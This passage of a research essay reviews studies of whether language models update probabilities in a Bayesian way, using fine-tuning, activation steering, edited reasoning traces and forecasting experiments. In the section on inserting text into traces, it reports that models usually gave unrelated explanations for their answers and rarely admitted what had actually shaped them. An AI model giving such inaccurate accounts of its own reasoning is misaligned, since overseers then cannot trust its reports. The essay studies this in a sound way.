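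The scale probably explains part of this. The human average can move by half a point, but a model must change its rating by at least one step on a ten-step scale. The study counted even tiny changes as movement, so a model could reasonably keep its rating the same and still be marked wrong on direction. When Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction, agreement rose to 49% for the best model. The two larger models did worse when given the whole series of news items.

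### Why the results differ

The models in the forecasting study had at most 8 billion parameters, and those without special training in reasoning did worst. Reasoning raised agreement from 22% to 34% in one pair of Llama-based models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break logical and probabilistic axioms less often, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the rule for an event and its negation. Results for Llama 3.1 8B are therefore a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

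Better models don't explain everything, because *Martingale Score* found predictable changes of confidence in reasoning too. The tasks also differ in what reasoning can contribute. In ProteinWorld, the model has every number it needs, and more steps bring it closer to the answer. On a forecasting question, it has to judge how much a headline matters, and no calculation can correct that judgment. If it interprets each consideration as support for its first guess, more reasoning can make the error larger. To separate the effect of the model from that of the task, researchers could give one strong model the same problem twice, once with the likelihoods stated and once with only a description of the evidence.

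### Training models to update

Researchers have also tried to teach models to update. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues used a five-round game in which a model recommends flights to a user. In each round, the model picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer the user's tastes from these choices.

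They trained one copy of a model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The assistant is sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds, but its recommendations depend only on the evidence so far, so they show the model what that evidence supports. The user's true choices may also depend on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed. For example, if the user has chosen one flight that was both cheap and short, nobody can yet tell whether the user prefers short flights, but that preference may determine the next choice.

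Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined how these models reached their recommendations, concentrating on versions of Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices. The original model did little better than chance (one in three). Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either trained copy, as Bayes' rule requires.

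The agreement could have been imitation, since the training data contained recommendations but no probabilities. The researchers therefore looked for the user's tastes in the models' activations. They could read a probability distribution over those tastes from both trained copies, though more accurately from the copy that had learned from the assistant.

They then changed this state. For each taste, such as a liking for cheap flights, they averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the evidence strongly supported it. They mixed this average into the activations on new problems, starting just after the user's fourth choice, and checked whether the fifth recommendation changed exactly when it should have. A model that ignored the new state would score 50%. The copy trained on the assistant scored 77%, and the copy trained on true choices scored 52%. Adding a random pattern of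 the same size had almost no effect.

So the first copy has a state that represents uncertain tastes and affects its recommendations roughly as it should, given what it represents. The state passes the first two tests for inferential work, though imperfectly. It also forms before the model has finished reading the next three flights, so it isn't just a by-product of the recommendation. In at least one narrow task, then, the copy has the kind of combination of belief and goal that Goldstein thought language models lacked. The intervention was necessary because a model's activations can contain such information even when the model hardly uses it, as happened in the copy trained on true choices.

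In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the tastes they had read from each copy and calculated the best flight themselves. This raised agreement with the assistant by only 2 points for the copy trained on the assistant, but by 9 points for the other copy. So the first copy was already using its information about tastes almost as well as an exact calculation could, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from that information being imprecise.

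The model doesn't seem to apply Bayes' rule one step at a time, however. When the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model had to pass a running judgment from round to round, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it gather information from all the rounds at once, agreement fell only to 68%. The model's usual method is probably closer to the second, which is legitimate because Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is still not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. But "imitation" understates what it does, since a model that had only copied recommendations would not be expected to respond correctly when someone changed the state behind them.

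The third test, transfer to new tasks, is less settled. Atwell and colleagues report that the benefits Qiu and colleagues found appear to extend beyond the training task. But Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the model's internal state only in the flight task. Better recommendations elsewhere could come from a general tendency to weigh evidence, or from separate skills that the training improved. If the model represents a user's dislike of high prices as a belief about the user, changing that representation should also change which hotel it recommends.

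## Probabilities written in the middle of a language model's reasoning

The model that recommended flights had information about a user's tastes in its activations but never wrote it down. A model that writes out its reasoning can state a probability and then continue from it. Asked about a patient with a positive test, it might write: "About 20% of patients like this have the infection. A positive result is four times as likely in patients who have it as in patients who don't. So the chance is now about 50%." The model might have reached 50% without using the 20%, even though the 20% looks like a step towards it.

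### Three things a written probability can be

Later steps may use the 20% as an intermediate result. The model can read it from the trace, multiply the odds by four and get 50%. A person doing long division uses the digits she has already written in much the same way.

The 20% may instead be a report of an opinion the model had already formed. Its activations might have come to represent a fairly low risk while it processed the question, and that state might have led separately to both the "20%" and the final answer. The insurance clerk's figure was also a report of this kind if he was already confident of fraud when he refused the claim.

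The 20% may instead be imitation of how forecasters write. They often begin with a sentence such as "the base rate is about 20%", and a model trained on their writing will tend to produce similar sentences. The figure would then not reflect any belief about this patient and would have no effect on the answer.

The table shows what each reading predicts if researchers intervene.

| The written number is | If they change the number | If they change the model's internal opinion before it writes |
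|---|---|---|
| An intermediate result | The conclusion changes as the new number requires | The number changes and the conclusion follows it |
| A report | The conclusion stays about the same | The number and the conclusion both change |
| A copied phrase | The conclusion stays about the same | The conclusion may change, but the number doesn't |

Activation steering is one way to change a model's internal degree of belief. If the written probability and the conclusion both change, researchers can restore the original probability and check whether the original conclusion returns.

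A number can also start as a report and become an intermediate result, as the clerk's figure did for the supervisor who read it. A model that has written "20%" is in the position of both the clerk and the supervisor, because it produced the figure and will use the text containing it to produce the next word.

### Changing the prior from 0.2 to 0.05

The most direct test is to edit the trace. Researchers would let the model reason about the patient, stop it just after it writes a prior of 0.2, replace the figure with 0.05 and let it continue. The prior odds would be 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 4, and multiplying them by the unchanged likelihood ratio of 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 19. The model's answer should fall from 0.5 to 4/23, or about 0.17, if it uses the written prior, and stay near 0.5 if the figure is only a report or a copied phrase.

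For comparison, the researchers would change an irrelevant number, such as the patient's bed number, from 20 to 5. If that changes the answer about as much, the edits are probably just disrupting the model.

The question should describe the patient and let the model supply its own prior. If the question stated the prior, the edited trace would contradict it, and the model could go back to the original figure. Even without a stated prior, the model might write that 5% looks too low and correct it, which would suggest it had an estimate of the risk that didn't depend on the written figure.

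A lower number might also pull the answer down without any inference, as an arbitrary number can do to people's estimates. To check for this, researchers could use traces that state the prior as a 0.8 chance that the patient is not infected, and change 0.8 to 0.95. The written number goes up, but the answer should still fall to 0.17. They could also try priors of 0.1 and 0.5, which should give about 0.31 and 0.8, and a prior of 0.2 with a likelihood ratio of 9, which should give 0.69. A model whose answers moved in the right direction each time, but not far enough, would still be using the numbers.

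None of the experiments below makes exactly this change. They insert other text into the trace, cut it short, remove evidence, or write probabilities into the prompt, so each provides only part of the answer.

### Inserting text into a trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether text in a model's reasoning trace can change its answer. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, chosen because the models almost always included one item (in this case, Einstein). They began the trace with a sentence saying the model should leave that item out, then let the model continue. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, and others gave an absurd one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

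Each model answered each request 100 times in each condition. The table shows how often the expected item appeared.

| Model | Nothing inserted | Plausible reason | Absurd reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Text in a trace can therefore have a large effect on the answer. But the inserted sentence named the item to leave out, so the models only had to follow an instruction. With the figure 0.05, a model would have to work out that it should answer 0.17.

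How good the reasons were seems to have mattered little, since DeepSeek-R1 left the item out more often when the reason was absurd than when it was plausible. The absurd sentences were also more forceful, with "must" instead of "should" and some words in capitals, which may explain the difference.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the reason was absurd, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence 5.1% of the time, Qwen3-235B 17.9% and Qwen3-8B 1.0%. When the reason was plausible, the rates were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. Otherwise the models usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Asking a model whether it used the 20% therefore can't replace changing that figure and checking whether the answer changes.

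### Answers that settle early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for when a model's answer stops changing. They made the model answer before any reasoning, then cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and made it answer immediately. They compared the answers from each trace.

The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from start to finish, for two of the models they tested.

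| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B (high reasoning setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Maths problems with numerical answers | 19.4% | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |

Datta and colleagues report that, across all four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. The tasks differed widely, however. The paper's title describes tool choice well but maths problems poorly, since Qwen3-4B changed its answer to those about seven times on average. Even there, 43% of the reasoning came after the last change.

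Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged may still matter. A model that checks a sum and finds no mistake will keep its answer, but it would have changed the answer if it had found a mistake. Its confidence can also rise or fall while the answer stays the same.

This method, combined with the editing test, would help researchers apply the fourth test for inferential work, which is whether the model had already settled on its conclusion. They could ask the model for the probability of infection just before it writes its prior. If the answer is already 50%, the prior is unlikely to have produced that figure.

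### Forecasts without reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast. It answers questions such as where a court hearing will take place, usually with news articles to draw on, and states how likely its answer is to be right. The researchers had it answer each question ten times after normal reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning trace, which forced it to answer immediately, and compared the two sets of answers.

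Skipping the reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence. Across the main set of 302 questions, its average confidence with reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average confidence without reasoning, where 1 would mean the same ordering of questions. Its confidence did not generally shift up or down either. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

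The results were somewhat weaker on two sets of questions unlike those in the model's training. The rank correlations were 0.87 and 0.78, and the answers matched on 64% and 56% of questions.

On a third of the main questions, the model's usual answer changed but its confidence mostly didn't. This suggests that its confidence depends more on how hard the question seems than on the trace's argument for a particular answer. Sarfati and colleagues reach a similar view. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended with the same answer 72% of the time.

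These results count against the idea that the model works out its stated probability in the trace. But they concern only the final probability and don't test the numbers inside the trace, since the model writes none when it skips its reasoning. Averaging over ten runs could also hide the influence of those numbers. Suppose the model writes a base rate of 30% in half its traces and 50% in the other half, and each time gives the same figure as its final confidence. Its average confidence would be 40%. It might also give 40% without reasoning, even though the choice of base rate changed its final confidence by 20 points.

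### Removing the evidence for a forecast

In a separate experiment with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the forecasting model, Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed together. In 460 of 1,303 cases, removing an article moved the average stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it normally would between two runs with the same articles.

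The researchers had also trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations whether the model's answer was right. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability. An article can apparently change the model's internal state and its forecast while leaving the argument in the trace almost the same. We would expect this if the final probability comes from an opinion formed outside the written argument.

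However, the experiment can't show whether the numbers inside the traces changed, because Sarfati and colleagues compared traces by how many words and character sequences they shared. Two traces that differed only in having "about 40%" instead of "about 60%" would look almost identical by that measure. Each average also came from only three runs, so some of the shifts of more than five points may be due to chance.

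The traces were more informative when the researchers added a fabricated article instead. On 81.2% of 489 questions, the model changed its forecast as the article suggested and cited the article. On only 2.5%, it changed its forecast this way without mentioning the article.

### Probabilities in strategic games

In a game, it is clearer how a probability should affect a decision. Suppose action A earns 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always earns 5. If a player thinks there is a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, playing A is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points on average, so she should choose it. If she thinks the chance is 30%, A is worth 3.8, so she should choose B.

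Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three language models in repeated games of this kind, a simplified form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. They used probes on the models' activations to estimate the models' beliefs about their opponents, and found that the links from evidence to belief and from belief to action were both weak.

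In four of five comparisons, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the estimates the models output when asked. In the early rounds of the repeated games, the probes' estimates changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But by the tenth round, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen by more than half, and the estimates were moving too little in response to new evidence.

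The models made poor use of these estimates. In about 95% of the repeated games, a program that chose the best action given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. When the researchers steered the activations towards a different estimate, the model's play in these games moved towards the best play for that estimate in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the probes' estimates into the prompt, which is the part of their study closest to the editing test. The written estimates changed the models' choices considerably but didn't reliably earn them more points. In the repeated games, the best response to those estimates would nearly always have earned more points, so the models were evidently influenced by the numbers but didn't use them well. This was partly because the models were biased towards the action labelled A, a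 bias the written estimates partly corrected.

These numbers were in the prompt, not in a reasoning trace, and the location may matter. In a small comparison by Hao and colleagues, models treated an inserted sentence as their own decision only when it was in the trace. The instructions for the repeated games also limited replies to a single letter, so the models had no space to calculate. A more recent model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap between belief and action in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

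### Training a model to state its confidence

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained small models to give a confidence figure from 0 to 100 after each answer to a maths problem. They set the target figure for each problem by having the model attempt it ten times and counting how often it succeeded. The training scored only the confidence figure, not the reasoning or the answer.

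The reasoning changed anyway. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters checked its own work in fewer than 1.5% of its solutions before training and in 20% afterwards, mainly on problems where it then reported low confidence. Its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on problems like those in its training, and from 41.2% to 56.6% on a harder set.

The training probably strengthened an internal state of uncertainty that leads the model first to check its work and then to write a low confidence figure. The figure can't have caused the checking in the same response, because the model writes it after the answer.

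The values of the figures did matter during training. When Jang and colleagues assigned them at random, the model's accuracy was about 69.2%, only half a percentage point higher than before training, and most of the extra reasoning disappeared. When they put the figure before the reasoning, where it could have guided the solution, the model became less accurate than it had been before training. The loss was worst when nothing in the training kept the model close to its original way of reasoning, so the training may simply have damaged its reasoning.

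Damani and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Sarfati and colleagues summarize, trains a model to state its confidence by rewarding it for both accuracy and calibration. Training that rewards only correct answers treats a confident mistake and a cautious wrong guess alike. RLCR adds a term based on the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the two parts are simply added, a model that states a confidence of q receives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If its real chance of being right is p, its average reward is

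p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.27 if it says 90%.

The reward therefore encourages accurate confidence. It can also encourage reasoning that helps the model judge its chances of being right, because the model reasons before it states its confidence. But the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so a model gets no direct credit for writing an accurate 20% in the middle of its trace or for using that figure correctly.

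### Earlier answers that inflate later certainty

Text in a reasoning trace can also raise a later probability without justifying the increase. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, and the model answered 3 inches with and without reasoning. But the token probability of this wrong answer rose sharply as the trace converged on it.

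To find out why, they took 3,900 responses in which the final answer had already appeared in the trace, blanked out each earlier mention, and recalculated the token probability of the same final answer. They measured how well these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
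| Normal reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

Blanking out the answer restored most of what the token probabilities had lost. Writing "3 inches" several times adds no information about the image, so it is no reason for greater confidence. But the repetition raises the token probability of "3 inches" by making it easier to predict as the next piece of text. The models did not become systematically more confident when Welch and colleagues asked them whether their answers were correct. The result was less clear on mathematical questions, where blanking out random tokens also did a lot of damage.

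In the same way, repeating "about 70%" in a trace could make 70% a likely final answer, however weak the reasons for it. The editing test should therefore change the prior, not a draft of the conclusion. If researchers changed a draft from 50% to 17% and the model then answered 17%, it might only be repeating the figure. To get from a prior of 0.05 to an answer of 0.17, the model has to combine the prior with the likelihood ratio.

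### Why calculation and forecasting seem to differ

Reasoning brought models close to the exact answer in the simple version of ProteinWorld but made little difference to Eternis-Forecaster's forecasts. One likely explanation is that a model cannot solve a task like ProteinWorld well without calculating, so changing the prior should change the conclusion. The results of Datta and colleagues fit this explanation, since the same model that often settled on a multiple-choice answer at once rarely did so with a numerical one.

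On a forecasting question, the model can judge the overall probability as directly as the weight of each piece of news. So it may have an answer before it writes any figures, and the figures may be reports of that answer or copied phrases.

Calculation also helps less when the model has to guess the inputs. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and three independent headlines should each get a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The correct probability is then 77%, but if the model gives each headline a ratio of 3, it will get 96%. Even with the right ratio, the model can go wrong by counting the headlines separately when they all repeat the same report. In that case it should count the report only once and answer 60%.

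*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models for Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse. The study tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about events that December. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and the Bayesian prompt worsened the score by 0.03 compared with a plain request for a probability. It also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Asking the models to start from a base rate improved the score by 0.011, but this could have been chance.

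We would expect such extreme forecasts if the models exaggerated the evidence or counted it twice, though we can't confirm that from the scores alone. The Bayesian prompt changed the forecasts, so the calculations it led to may have affected the answers. A written probability can contribute to a model's inference even if it makes the forecast less accurate.

### What accuracy leaves open

We can't tell from a forecaster's accuracy which reasoning steps determined the forecast, just as we couldn't tell from the three doctors' identical answers of 0.5 how each had reached that number. A model may apply Bayes' rule exactly and still forecast badly because its prior was wrong.

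Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make a related point about training that rewards only a correct final answer. Let x be the question, y the correct answer and z a possible trace. The model's average reward on the question is its overall probability of giving the correct answer,

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every trace the model might write. How sensible a trace is doesn't appear in the formula. What counts is how often the model writes the trace and how often the correct answer follows it.

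A score based only on the final probability doesn't show whether a model calculated it correctly from the figures it wrote earlier. Suppose one model writes a prior of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 4, and correctly concludes that the probability is 50%. Another model, answering the same question, writes a prior of 40% and the same ratio, and also concludes 50%. Both get the same score, although the second model's figures give 73%.

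Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on how far a reasoning trace can drift from ordinary human language, whereas training on worked examples does. A particular model may still drift very little. When a trace does drift, its words can change in meaning as well as style. In one of their examples, a small model rewarded only for its final answers wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem concerned the cost of grooming it.

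A figure such as "20%" could similarly come to mean something other than a 20% chance. The model might then respond consistently to changes in the figure, but not by the amounts that Bayes' rule requires, so it could fail the editing test even if it forecasts well.
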